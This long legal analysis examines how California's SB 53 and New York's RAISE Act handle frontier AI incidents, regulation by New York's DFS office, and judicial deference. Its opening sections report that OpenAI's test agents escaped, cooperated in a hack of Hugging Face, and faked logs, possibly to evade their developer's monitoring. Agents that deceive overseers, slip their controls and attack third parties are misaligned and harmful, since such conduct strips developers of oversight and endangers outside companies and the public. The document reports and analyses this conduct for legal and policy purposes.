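Why the agents faked the logs also matters. If they did it to hide the escape from OpenAI's staff, they were plainly deceiving their developer to subvert its monitoring. If they were only trying to make stolen answers look like honest work, they were deceiving whoever graded the test, and it is less clear that grading counts as monitoring.

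Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack on another company and hid some of what they did, which is good evidence that the models were more dangerous than their developer had assumed. But the Attorney General has since alleged that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI was testing "models it knew to be dangerous". These allegations would help him show that a risk was foreseeable, as the definition of catastrophic risk requires. They would also help OpenAI argue that the attack confirmed a danger it already knew about, and so didn't demonstrate an increase in risk.

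METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August, after Snow testified, so he may not have known about the faked logs. Mission Local's later article covers both the logs and the office's position but doesn't quote the office on how the logs affect its answer. If OpenAI learned of the faking only after the attack, its 15 days to report the deception might also have started later.

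The wording of the law affected whether the attack had to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the same attack was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, though similar future incidents may not be. GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

A California report might not have revealed much. SB 53 requires the reporting form to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. OpenAI's regular summaries of internal-use risk could discuss the attack even if it didn't qualify, but they are confidential too.

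### The Attorney General's investigation and lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, lists consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights as the areas of law in which he said he was watching the wider AI industry. SB 53 is not on the list. In a separate announcement, the California Department of Justice said it was monitoring the industry's "compliance with California laws", which would include SB 53.

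Bonta also had some influence over OpenAI that didn't depend on any AI statute. In 2025 he allowed the company to restructure after it signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

At the end of September, Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena sought more details about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose. Bonta later alleged that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

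On November 16 the California Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and the part of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs, which set out the main accusations, cite SB 53.

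Some of those accusations would nevertheless fit an SB 53 case:

- Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies belong to OpenAI's legally required framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53.
- He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

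Bonta could also use SB 53 in a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because a practice can be "unlawful" under that law if it violates another statute. If he argued that OpenAI's practices were unlawful because they violated SB 53, the judge might have to interpret SB 53's terms. He can avoid that by arguing instead that the practices were unfair or that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public.

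*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), published the day Bonta filed the suit, contains no reply from OpenAI to Johnson's request for comment. OpenAI had already accepted in July that it needed to strengthen its models' alignment, its protections during tests and its monitoring of internal testing, according to KQED. In August it asked California to add a requirement for monitoring during training and evaluation to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). That request suggests that OpenAI doesn't think SB 53 already requires this.

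### Why Bonta might have chosen older laws

In a newsletter about the suit, Bonta wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" and "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Those are reasons to sue OpenAI, but they don't explain why he relied on these two laws, so any explanation of that choice is an inference.

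Bonta may have wanted a court order more than a fine. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. That is a good reason to prefer the older laws if he believes, as he alleges, that OpenAI's tests still endanger the public. The complaint asks for an injunction and for abatement, which means removing the nuisance.

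Which law allows the larger penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so it takes 400 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one. If OpenAI made a single misleading statement and the judge counts it as one violation, SB 53 allows far more. If the judge counts a violation for each customer who received the statement, the Unfair Competition Law could easily allow more.

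The older laws also cover earlier conduct. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has repeatedly assured the public about its safeguards and has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so he couldn't use it to penalize misleading statements from 2025. The Unfair Competition Law already applied then, and it allows claims up to four years old.

An SB 53 claim might also have been harder to prove. If Bonta had accused OpenAI of failing to report the attack, the company could have answered that the state's reporting office saw no duty to report it. If he had accused it of violating its framework, he would have had to show which of its safety documents were legally binding and what their qualified promises meant, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A nuisance claim avoids those questions, though he still has to show that OpenAI's conduct interfered substantially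 and unreasonably with the rights of the public.

Finally, Bonta may not have had enough evidence yet for an SB 53 case. Such a case could depend on how OpenAI privately assessed its models' risks, and he says the company withheld much of what he asked for. The lawsuit gives him new ways to demand documents, and he could later ask to add SB 53 claims or bring a separate case. So suing under older laws doesn't show that he thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53.

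These explanations are compatible, and the difference in remedies seems the most convincing because it appears in the complaint's title. All of them suggest that Bonta can act against unsafe testing without first deciding what a "critical safety incident" is. That helps if the aim is to stop the testing quickly, but not if another developer's agents escape next month and the developer needs to know within 15 days whether to file a report.

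If the judge rules that the attack was foreseeable, that won't establish that a catastrophe was foreseeable in SB 53's sense. A settlement would leave SB 53's reporting rule as unclear as before.

OpenAI could also raise SB 53 in its defense. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that the Legislature has specifically permitted. OpenAI might argue that the Legislature considered the dangers of frontier AI in SB 53 and chose to require disclosure rather than any particular standard of testing. Bonta would have a good answer, because SB 53 expressly preserves duties under other laws, and not requiring a safeguard is different from permitting a company to endanger others. The judge would then have to interpret SB 53, but only to decide how it relates to other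 laws, and might not need to define "catastrophic risk."

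## What can New York's new office define by regulation?

The DFS office can probably define the unclear terms in the RAISE Act by regulation, as long as its definitions are reasonable readings of the act's words. It can't change the act's numbers or decide how safe a model must be before release. No court has ruled on the office's power, and there are reasonable arguments that it is narrower than this.

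### What section 1429 authorizes

The office's power to make regulations comes from two sentences in section 1429 of the General Business Law. The first lets it adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", where "this article" means the whole RAISE Act. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's advisory, calls this authority broad and contrasts it with SB 53.

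Under the second sentence, the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. Examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

Because an office needs no permission to consider something, a court would probably read "consider" as also allowing the office to adopt such requirements. A developer could argue that the legislature used "adopt" in the previous sentence, so it must have meant something weaker by "consider", perhaps studying new requirements and recommending them to lawmakers. That reading fits poorly with the section's heading, "Rulemaking authority".

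The act's list of penalties doesn't mention breaking a regulation. This hardly matters for a regulation that defines a term such as "expert-level assistance", because it would change what the existing duties require, and the Attorney General can already sue large developers over those. A regulation that created a new report would be harder to enforce. The Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to send a document required "under this article", but the developer could argue that only the regulation required the report. The Attorney General would answer that the regulation was itself made under the article.

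### Does "implement" include "define"?

The best argument that the office can define terms by regulation is that it has to review incident reports and publish figures on critical safety incidents, and it can't do either without deciding which events qualify. The definitions are also among "the provisions of this article", and section 1429 doesn't exclude them.

New York's legislature copied most of the text of California's SB 53 but added a general power to make regulations, which it presumably intended to have some effect. According to DWT, Governor Hochul complained when she signed the original bill that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Letting an office add detail is one way to address that complaint, although the amendments also addressed it by rewriting the obligations.

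A developer would first point out that section 1429 mentions only implementing, whereas section 301 of New York's Insurance Law lets the same department make regulations "interpreting" that law. Section 302 of the Financial Services Law also gives the department a general power to interpret, but that power concerns financial products and services. It would be a poor basis for defining a term that applies to AI laboratories, which the department had no general authority over before the RAISE Act.

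The developer could add that the legislature was explicit when it wanted the office to supply details. It let the office prescribe the contents of the disclosure statement and designate federal reporting standards. But it defined "catastrophic risk" at length and did not add "as further defined by the office". It also told the office to recommend updates to the act, which suggests that changing a definition is up to lawmakers.

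These are fair points, but they are stronger objections to changing a definition than to clarifying one. The act defines "catastrophic risk" using terms it doesn't define, such as "materially contribute" and "expert-level assistance". Someone has to decide what those terms mean before the reporting system can treat developers alike, and doing so is a normal part of implementing a law.

### Where New York courts draw the line

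The statute's text limits what an agency can regulate, and so does the constitution, under which only the legislature can make law. In the leading case, *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, struck down a code adopted by New York's Public Health Council that restricted smoking in indoor areas open to the public. The council had broad authority to regulate on health matters, but Judge Titone wrote that it had "overstepped the boundaries of its lawfully delegated authority".

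Courts have since drawn four questions from the decision:

- Did the agency weigh costs and benefits under guidelines from the legislature, or make its own choices between broad policy goals?
- Did it fill in the details of a policy, or write a whole set of rules on a "clean slate"?
- Had the legislature repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject?
- Did the regulation draw on the agency's special expertise?

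The council did badly on all four. Its exceptions for places such as bars and small restaurants especially hurt its case because they rested on economic and social concerns rather than health, according to *Boreali et al v Axelrod*, a case summary in the Tobacco Control Laws database. The legislature had never told a health agency how to weigh public health against restaurants' income.

*Boreali* allows some regulations that involve policy choices. In *Matter of NYC C.L.A.S.H., Inc. v New York State Off. of Parks* (2016), the New York Court of Appeals called *Boreali* the "touchstone" for deciding whether an agency has gone too far, but upheld another smoking ban, this one issued by the state parks agency. The ban covered seven small parks in New York City and less than 5% of the 330,000-acre state park system, according to the New York Appellate Digest, which summarizes appeals decisions.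 The agency was deciding what people could do in some of the parks it runs, which is much closer to filling in details.

The most useful precedent for the DFS office is the department's own Insurance Regulation 187, which originally covered the advice that agents and brokers give to people buying annuities. It required recommendations to be "suitable" without defining the word. DFS later called this a "significant shortcoming" because the industry disagreed about what the word meant. In 2018 DFS amended the regulation to define "suitable", add a duty to act in the customer's best interest, and cover life insurance.

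A trade association and an insurance business sued, arguing that the amended regulation was too vague, went beyond the department's authority and had no rational basis. The trial court sided with DFS, but a mid-level appeals court held the amendment unconstitutionally vague. In October 2022 the Court of Appeals reversed and upheld the regulation. Judge Singas wrote in *In the Matter of Independent Insurance Agents and Brokers of New York* that DFS had "appropriately exercised its authority" and that the regulation was carefully considered and clear.

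The case helps the DFS office, but it differs in two ways. "Suitable" came from the department's own earlier regulation, so DFS was not defining a term that the legislature had written. The department could also rely on its express power to interpret the Insurance Law. On the other hand, DFS could use general insurance statutes to create a new duty to put customers first. Defining three words in a statute that it has to implement looks modest by comparison.

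The decision also suggests how precise a definition has to be. Someone who challenges a regulation as vague before it is enforced must show that it is vague in every application. Singas also accepted definitions based on what a reasonable person would think, and cited an earlier ruling that upheld a noise ordinance because it used that standard. The DFS office could therefore define a "foreseeable" risk as one that a reasonable frontier developer would foresee, without listing every test such a developer would run.

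The office would also need to give reasons for a definition. Courts uphold a New York regulation if it isn't arbitrary or irrational, according to *An administrative regulation, or an amendment to such regulation, will be sustained* (2022), a summary of the insurance case on the public-sector law blog NYPPL. If the office decided that a risk is "material" only above an annual probability of 1 in 100,000, it would have to explain why it chose that figure and not 1 in 10,000.

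### What the office could and could not change

However broad the power to implement is, a regulation can't contradict the statute. The office couldn't lower the threshold for deaths and serious injuries from more than 50 people to more than 20, even with excellent evidence that 50 is too high. The same limit runs through the rest of the act:

| Part of the act | A regulation the office could probably adopt | A regulation that would contradict the act |
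|---|---|---|
| "More than fifty people" | Deaths and serious injuries count together | More than 20 people is enough |
| Damage to or loss of property | Sales that victims missed during an outage count | A fall in victims' share prices counts |
| "Single incident" | Attacks by copies of a model following the same instruction count together | Unrelated attacks in the same year count together |
| 72 hours to report an incident | A developer has "learned" a fact once its security team knows it | Developers have 24 hours to report every incident |
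| More than 10^26 operations | A method for estimating operations when records are incomplete | A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is a frontier model |

The office couldn't avoid these limits by defining a term too broadly. If it defined "serious injury" to include a day of severe distress, an outage that severely distressed 51 people for a day would pass the threshold, even though the number 50 would still be in the act. A court would probably reject that definition because it doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of "serious injury".

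Some members of Congress want to give a federal official broader power to regulate. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a bill that would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the computing and revenue thresholds by regulation and set minimum requirements for frameworks. Section 1429 grants neither power.

### Two sample regulations

The DFS office could probably adopt this one:

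> A frontier model provides expert-level assistance if it enables a person to complete a step in creating or releasing a listed weapon that the person would otherwise have needed an expert's help to complete.

Under this definition, "expert-level" would refer to the effect of the advice rather than its quality, so patient coaching of a beginner could count.

Help that replaces an expert is a fair description of "expert-level" assistance, though a developer might object that the term naturally describes the answer and that the office had turned a test of the model into a test of the user. The definition also does well on the *Boreali* questions. It fills in a detail of a policy that the legislature chose, contains no exemption for economic reasons, and requires technical knowledge of how people might misuse models to write. The last point would be more convincing if the office had hired or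 consulted people with that knowledge.

A second regulation would probably fail:

> A large frontier developer may not deploy a frontier model that provides expert-level assistance until an independent evaluator certifies its safeguards. Developers with less than $2 billion in annual revenue are exempt.

The RAISE Act doesn't include this policy, though it may be sensible. The act requires a large developer to describe how it handles outside evaluation, but not to pass one. It bars deployment only if the developer hasn't filed its disclosure statement or hasn't paid its share of the office's costs. The original version prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature dropped that ban when it replaced the text. If the office adopted this policy by regulation, it would be restoring something much like that ban.

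The exemption makes matters worse because it trades safety against the cost to smaller companies, and the act gives the office no guidance on how to balance the two. The Public Health Council made a similar trade between health and the interests of bars.

StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in October would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices and would let the DFS office limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated AI research. The bill doesn't prove that the office lacks these powers now, since sponsors sometimes legislate just to be safe. But if the legislature debated these measures for several years without passing them, the *Boreali* case against adopting them by regulation would get stronger.

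The office could pursue part of the same aim through the second sentence of section 1429, which mentions additional publication requirements. It could require large developers to publish whether an outside evaluator had examined a model's safeguards and what the evaluator concluded. A developer could still release a model that the evaluator had criticized.

### How the office would make a regulation or explain the law without one

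The State Administrative Procedure Act sets the steps for an ordinary regulation. The agency publishes a notice in the *State Register*, a weekly official bulletin, with a statement of the regulation's expected costs and benefits. The public normally has at least 60 days to comment. If the agency makes substantial changes, it must publish a revised proposal and take comments for another 45 days. Finally, the agency answers the comments, files the final text with the Department of State and publishes a notice of adoption.

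A contested regulation can take much longer than those minimums. DFS proposed the latest major changes to its cybersecurity regulation in November 2022 and adopted them in November 2023. The amended insurance regulation went through two rounds of comments, and the lawsuit over it then lasted from November 2018 to October 2022. A definition of "materially contribute" might remain in doubt for years after the office adopted it.

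An agency can issue an emergency regulation that takes effect as soon as it is filed, for up to 90 days at first, if the agency finds that public health, safety or general welfare requires it. DFS's predecessor issued the first version of Regulation 187 this way in 2010. The office would have to explain why fixing an unclear definition couldn't wait for public comments, which would be easier after a serious incident.

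New York also lets agencies publish informal explanations of the law, which California mostly forbids. New York's administrative procedure act exempts from its rulemaking requirements "interpretive statements and statements of general policy" that only explain the law and have no legal effect of their own. The DFS office could therefore post its interpretation of "loss of control" on its website, and later change it, without a comment period.

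DFS already does this with its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since 2017. The department publishes answers to frequently asked questions about the regulation. One early question was whether companies had to report attacks that failed. The regulation required companies to report, within 72 hours, events reasonably likely to materially harm their normal operations. DFS answered that it expected most failed attacks not to qualify, but wanted companies to report those they judged serious enough to raise a concern.

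The department also explains the regulation in letters to the industry. Part 500 requires companies to update their risk assessments when technology materially changes their cyber risk. In September 2026 DFS told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models could require an update, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

The office could address many of the RAISE Act's ambiguities with similar answers. For example, it could describe a water-system attack that made 12 people ill and say whether it would expect a report. But financial companies take DFS's answers seriously partly because DFS enforces Part 500. Under the RAISE Act, the Attorney General brings most cases, so a developer would also want to know whether the Attorney General and the courts would agree with the office.

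A developer could ask the office for a declaratory ruling, a formal answer about how a law applies to particular facts. Under the procedure act, such a ruling binds the agency unless a court changes it. But an agency can issue one only on a statute "enforceable by it". The office can fine developers over disclosure statements and unpaid assessments, so it could rule on those. Whether it could rule on the meaning of "catastrophic risk" is less clear, because that term matters mainly to duties that the Attorney General enforces.

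### The office's smaller powers

A large developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use risk summaries less often than every three months. DWT advises companies to consider negotiating such a schedule, which gives the office some bargaining power. The office might agree to two summaries a year instead of four if the developer states in each one whether it measured risk before or after safeguards. The developer could refuse and keep filing every three months, so the office can use this bargaining power to encourage the statement but not to require it.

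The office has more control over the **disclosure statement**. Large developers must file it in the form the office prescribes, with "all the information required by the office". The act then lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The office could argue that it may ask for more, such as a list of the developer's frontier models and the computing power used to train each one. A developer could argue that the act's list shows what kind of information the legislature had in mind, and that computing power is a different kind.

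If the office won that argument, it could use the form to address one of the hardest questions about coverage. A form that asked for training computation would need instructions on what to count, including whether to count computation used for a larger model that helped train a smaller one. The instructions couldn't change the legal definition, but companies would all have to count computation the same way when they filed. At $1,000 a day, the fine for filing a year late would be $365,000, which is trivial for companies of this size. But the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, and being missing from it might embarrass a company more than the fine would.

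The office could also require developers, by regulation, to send it their frontier AI frameworks. Anyone can already read the published versions, so this would help most if the office could demand the passages that companies had redacted, but section 1429 doesn't mention unredacted copies. Developers would also worry about confidentiality, because the act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the public records law but not frameworks. They would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets, or on the office to write protections into its regulation.

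The office can recommend any change to the act in its annual report, starting in January 2028. Its remit is wider than that of California's Department of Technology, so it could propose a lower casualty threshold or a clearer definition of a critical safety incident. The report may also include any information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, so it could explain which kinds of events developers had reported unnecessarily.

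### Where the office stands in December 2026

The DFS office does not appear to have proposed any regulation under section 1429, opened a consultation on the act's terms or published its interpretation of them. Its visible work so far is the registration portal it opened in November. Large developers must register by January 1, 2027.

The office reports to the head of DFS, currently Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow. Its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, is deputy director and will oversee the rollout of the RAISE Act. Spangler describes him as a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school. The September announcement did not name a director.

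Section 1429 lets the office make regulations only for the RAISE Act, though the office may have other duties. When Hochul proposed it in January 2026, she described a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", according to the law firm Ogletree. It was also to coordinate policy on social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots.

DFS is consulting on AI, but its questions concern consumers and financial markets, not the meaning of "catastrophic risk". Around the start of December, Asrow asked financial companies and AI developers how they use AI agents with consumers, what those agents can do and how companies control them. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that the answers will inform future DFS policy.

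It is already too late for an ordinary regulation to be in force when the act takes effect. If the office published a proposal in the *State Register* on December 9, the 60-day comment period would run until February 7, 2027. Unless the office issues an emergency regulation or quick guidance, developers will have to rely on their own reading of the act when they decide whether to report an incident in January.

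## Whose reading would a court follow?

Judges in both states make the final decision on what these laws mean, and they can reject an official's reading. California judges give that reading more weight if the agency reached it carefully and has kept to it. In New York, the weight depends mainly on whether the question calls for expertise that judges lack. In both states, a valid regulation carries more weight than anything else an official can issue. Under these two laws, only New York's DFS office has general power to adopt regulations.

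Federal decisions on deference to agencies don't control how state courts read these state laws. For forty years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear federal statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The US Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), but that case concerned federal agencies. *No-Fault Regulations* (Polster and Mann, 2025) points out that New York courts still defer to state agencies on what their own regulations mean.

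### California judges weigh the agency's reasons

The leading California case is the state Supreme Court's *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Bd. of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha had given musical instruments to artists and dealers, and the state's tax board charged it about $700,000. Yamaha disputed the tax on gifts it had shipped out of state. An appeals court sided with the board, relying on a short note in the board's tax guide, first published in 1963, on when a gift is taxable. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the lower court should have interpreted the statute for itself, and sent the case back without deciding whether Yamaha owed the money.

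The court distinguished two kinds of agency rule. If the Legislature has given an agency power to make law, the agency's regulations have "the dignity of statutes", and a judge asks only whether the agency stayed within its power and whether the regulation is reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. If an agency is only explaining what it thinks a statute means, it is offering a legal opinion, and a judge decides how much weight to give it. The opinion gets more weight if the subject is technical and the agency knows it well, if senior officials considered the question carefully, or if the public could comment. It also gets more if the agency has held the same view since soon after the law passed, while an agency that keeps changing its position gets no deference.

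By that test, a judge would give little weight to Jonathan Snow's statement that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Snow's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, so it has some relevant experience. But he gave no reasons in the quoted remark, and there was no public comment. If the office published its reasoning and stuck to it for several years, its view would count for more.

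However, Justice Mosk wrote in a separate opinion in *Yamaha* that courts give no weight to an underground regulation, meaning a rule that an agency should have adopted formally but didn't. An explanation that applied to every developer would be more useful than a remark about one attack, but a court would be more likely to treat it as an underground regulation and ignore it.

The California Supreme Court reaffirmed *Yamaha* in *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com* (2025). The state's utilities commission had cut the price that power companies pay customers for electricity from rooftop solar panels. An appeals court upheld the cut under a "uniquely deferential" test that it applied only to the commission. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's client alert *California Supreme Court Rejects “Uniquely Deferential”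 Standard For Review Of Decisions* (2025). The justices found none of the Attorney General's arguments for the appeals court's approach persuasive.

The court also confirmed that judges decide for themselves whether an agency has lawmaking power. If the Office of Emergency Services claimed an implied power under SB 53 to define "critical safety incident", a judge wouldn't defer to the office on whether that power exists.

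An agency can still win without deference. When the solar case returned to the appeals court, the judges affirmed their original opinion, according to a March 2026 headline on a University of San Diego blog.

### New York judges ask whether the question needs expertise

New York's rule comes from *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980), a decision of the state's Court of Appeals. Otto Kurcsics lost $1,400 a month in wages after a car hit him on his motorcycle. State law let him recover lost earnings of up to $1,000 a month from the driver's insurer, after a 20% deduction. The insurer applied the limit before the deduction and paid him $800 a month. Kurcsics applied the deduction first, which left $1,120, and the limit reduced that to $1,000. A regulation adopted by the state's Superintendent of Insurance supported the insurer's calculation, but the court sided with Kurcsics.

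The court explained when an agency's reading counts:

- If the question requires knowledge of how an industry works in practice, or an evaluation of facts, courts uphold the agency's reading unless it is irrational or unreasonable.
- If the question is one of "pure statutory reading and analysis", the agency's view gets much less weight.
- If the agency's reading contradicts the clear words of the statute, it gets none.

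Judge Gabrielli dissented. He thought the statute could reasonably be read either way, so the court should have accepted the reading of the official who administered it. His objection points to a weakness in the rule. Almost any dispute over a definition can be described as a question of pure reading, so a judge who disagrees with an agency can usually avoid deferring to it.

The New York Court of Appeals has since applied the rule to the Attorney General. *In re Wang v James* (2023) concerned a doctor who had examined a prisoner's biopsy and wanted the state to defend him against a malpractice claim. The law covered professionals who treated prisoners "at the request of" the prison department, and Attorney General Letitia James read this to require an express request. The judges held that they owed her reading no deference because interpreting those words required no special expertise, but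 they agreed with her after reading the statute themselves.

Courts can also defer to an agency when it applies a broad statutory term to particular facts, but the New York Court of Appeals noted in a footnote in *Wang* that it has rarely deferred on that basis since *Kurcsics*. The DFS office therefore can't assume that judges will defer to it merely because "catastrophic risk" is a broad term.

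Several ambiguities in the RAISE Act seem to be ones a judge could resolve from the text alone. For example, whether "arising from a single incident" limits deaths as well as property damage is a question of grammar that requires no knowledge of AI. It is harder for a judge to decide whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", because that depends on what the deception reveals about the model. A court could give the DFS office's view significant weight on that question.

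The DFS office would first need expertise in frontier AI to earn a court's deference. When the Court of Appeals upheld an insurance regulation in 2005, it deferred to the Superintendent's "special competence and expertise with respect to the insurance industry", as quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Mallela* (2020). DFS has supervised insurers for decades, but that experience doesn't teach it how to evaluate a frontier model. The office's claim to expertise will be much stronger after it has hired more staff and reviewed a few years of incident reports.

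The office could also gain influence by adopting regulations and then interpreting them. In *Government Employees Insurance Company v. Mayzenberg* (2025), a New York Court of Appeals case, GEICO had refused to pay an acupuncturist who had allegedly spent nearly 80% of his revenue on illegal payments for patient referrals. GEICO relied on a DFS regulation that denies payment to providers who fail to meet licensing requirements. DFS wasn't a party to the case, but it filed a brief arguing that its regulation didn't cover this kind of misconduct, and the court deferred to DFS. Chief Judge Wilson dissented, partly because he thought DFS had taken the opposite position in earlier cases.

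The DFS office could use the same approach under the RAISE Act. If it defined "expert-level assistance" by regulation as help with a step that would otherwise need an expert, people would soon argue about what counts as a step. If the Attorney General sued, the office could answer in a brief, and the court would probably accept any rational answer consistent with the regulation's wording. The court would defer less to the office's reading of the statute itself.

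### How the official documents rank

The table goes from the most to the least authoritative, though the order can change with the question.

| Document | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid regulation | Binding, but the only express power is to designate federal reporting standards | Binding if the DFS office had power to adopt it and its reading is rational; a judge may still reject its reading of the act's plain words |
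| Formal opinion of the Attorney General | Not binding, but judges often give it weight | Not binding; a judge may cite it but owes it no deference on a question of pure reading |
| Agency guidance | Weight depends on care, consistency and expertise; none if it is an underground regulation | Weight mainly on technical questions |
| Position taken in a lawsuit | Little weight | Little weight on the act itself; considerable weight if DFS is explaining its own regulation |
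| Settlement | Binds only those who agreed to it | Binds only those who agreed to it |

In New York, guidance from the DFS office could well count for more than an Attorney General's opinion on a technical question, because the office reviews the incident reports. Neither would count for much on a question of grammar. Judges do sometimes use the Attorney General's opinions as support, though. In *Wang*, the New York Court of Appeals cited one from 1980 in a footnote about the purpose of the law in that case.

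Courts give little weight to a position taken in a lawsuit because an official may have adopted it only to win. In an earlier tax case that the California Supreme Court discussed in *Yamaha*, the tax board decided that a company's leases of water-conditioning equipment were taxable. The board had no regulation or general ruling on the subject, so the court treated its view as "merely its litigating position". If Attorney General Bonta first announced his reading of SB 53 in a complaint, a California judge would treat it in much the same way.

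Settlements rank last because they record what two sides agreed to, which may differ from what either thinks the law means. Other companies' lawyers would still read them closely to learn what the Attorney General wants.

### When the DFS office and the Attorney General disagree

In New York the DFS office makes the rules but the Attorney General brings most of the cases, so the two could act on different readings of the same term.

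Imagine the DFS office posts guidance on its website saying developers need not report harm from a materialized catastrophic risk unless it affects more than 50 people or exceeds $1 billion. A model then hacks a water system and makes 12 people ill. The developer relies on the guidance and files nothing. The Attorney General believes any harm must be reported and sues for the maximum penalty of $1 million.

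The guidance doesn't bind the Attorney General, and it probably wouldn't decide the case. Whether "harm" has a minimum looks like a question of statutory interpretation alone, so the judge would study the act and decide. If the judge agreed with the Attorney General, the developer would have broken the law by following the state's guidance. Similarly, the insurer in *Kurcsics* had paid the amount the Superintendent's regulation called for, but the New York Court of Appeals ruled that it owed another $200 a month, interest of 2% a month and Kurcsics' reasonable legal fees.

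The developer could argue that the state shouldn't be allowed to punish it for relying on an official's word, but New York courts seldom accept that argument. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the Court of Appeals let the city partly revoke a building permit that an official had issued by mistake, and the owner eventually had to remove the top 12 floors of a Manhattan apartment building. The RAISE Act's good-faith exemption wouldn't help the developer either, because it covers only statements.

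The guidance could still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. A judge is unlikely to treat a company that followed official advice as harshly as one that hid an incident. The Attorney General might also decide not to sue. The office normally represents state agencies in court, and seeking a fine from a company that had followed an agency's advice would look odd. The Attorney General also might not learn of the incident, since the developer filed no report for the DFS office to pass on.

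If instead the DFS office wanted a report whenever anyone was hurt, but the Attorney General thought the act required reports only of catastrophes, a developer that ignored the office's guidance would face no penalty. The office can't fine anyone for a missing report, and the Attorney General wouldn't sue. The office therefore depends on the Attorney General to enforce its stricter readings.

A valid regulation would prevent a penalty in the first case but wouldn't guarantee one in the second. If the office had adopted the 50-person minimum by regulation and a court upheld it, the Attorney General couldn't win a penalty over 12 illnesses. But if the office adopted a regulation requiring reports of every injury, the Attorney General still wouldn't have to sue a company that broke it.

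A declaratory ruling protects a developer less than a regulation does. The ruling would bind the DFS office, but section 204 of the State Administrative Procedure Act, which governs these rulings, doesn't mention the Attorney General or other companies. The Attorney General could therefore argue in court that the ruling was wrong.

Such a ruling would be most useful on who is covered, which the office has to decide anyway when it enforces the disclosure requirement. A company that fine-tunes another firm's model could describe its training and ask whether it is covered. If the office said no, it couldn't then fine the company $1,000 a day on the same facts. But the duty to publish a framework depends on the same definition of a large frontier developer. The Attorney General could still sue the company for having no framework, and the judge would have to decide whether the office's answer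 was right.

The two New York offices could avoid most of these problems by issuing guidance together. Joint guidance wouldn't bind a court or a future Attorney General, but developers would know that the current Attorney General agreed with it.

### Broad readings and fair notice

When a term in SB 53 has a broad and a narrow reading, the Attorney General could defend the broad one by citing both the California Legislature's instruction to construe the act liberally and *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996). In that case, the state sued faucet makers under a law against releasing toxic chemicals into sources of drinking water, because lead was leaching from their faucets. The California Supreme Court rejected the companies' argument that tap water wasn't a "source", and explained that courts should generally give civil laws that protect the public a broad reading.

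A developer would answer that the state can't penalize a company under a rule it had no fair chance to understand. This principle, called **fair notice**, is part of the constitutional right to due process. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters because the regulator had adopted a stricter policy on brief swearing and nudity only after the broadcasts.

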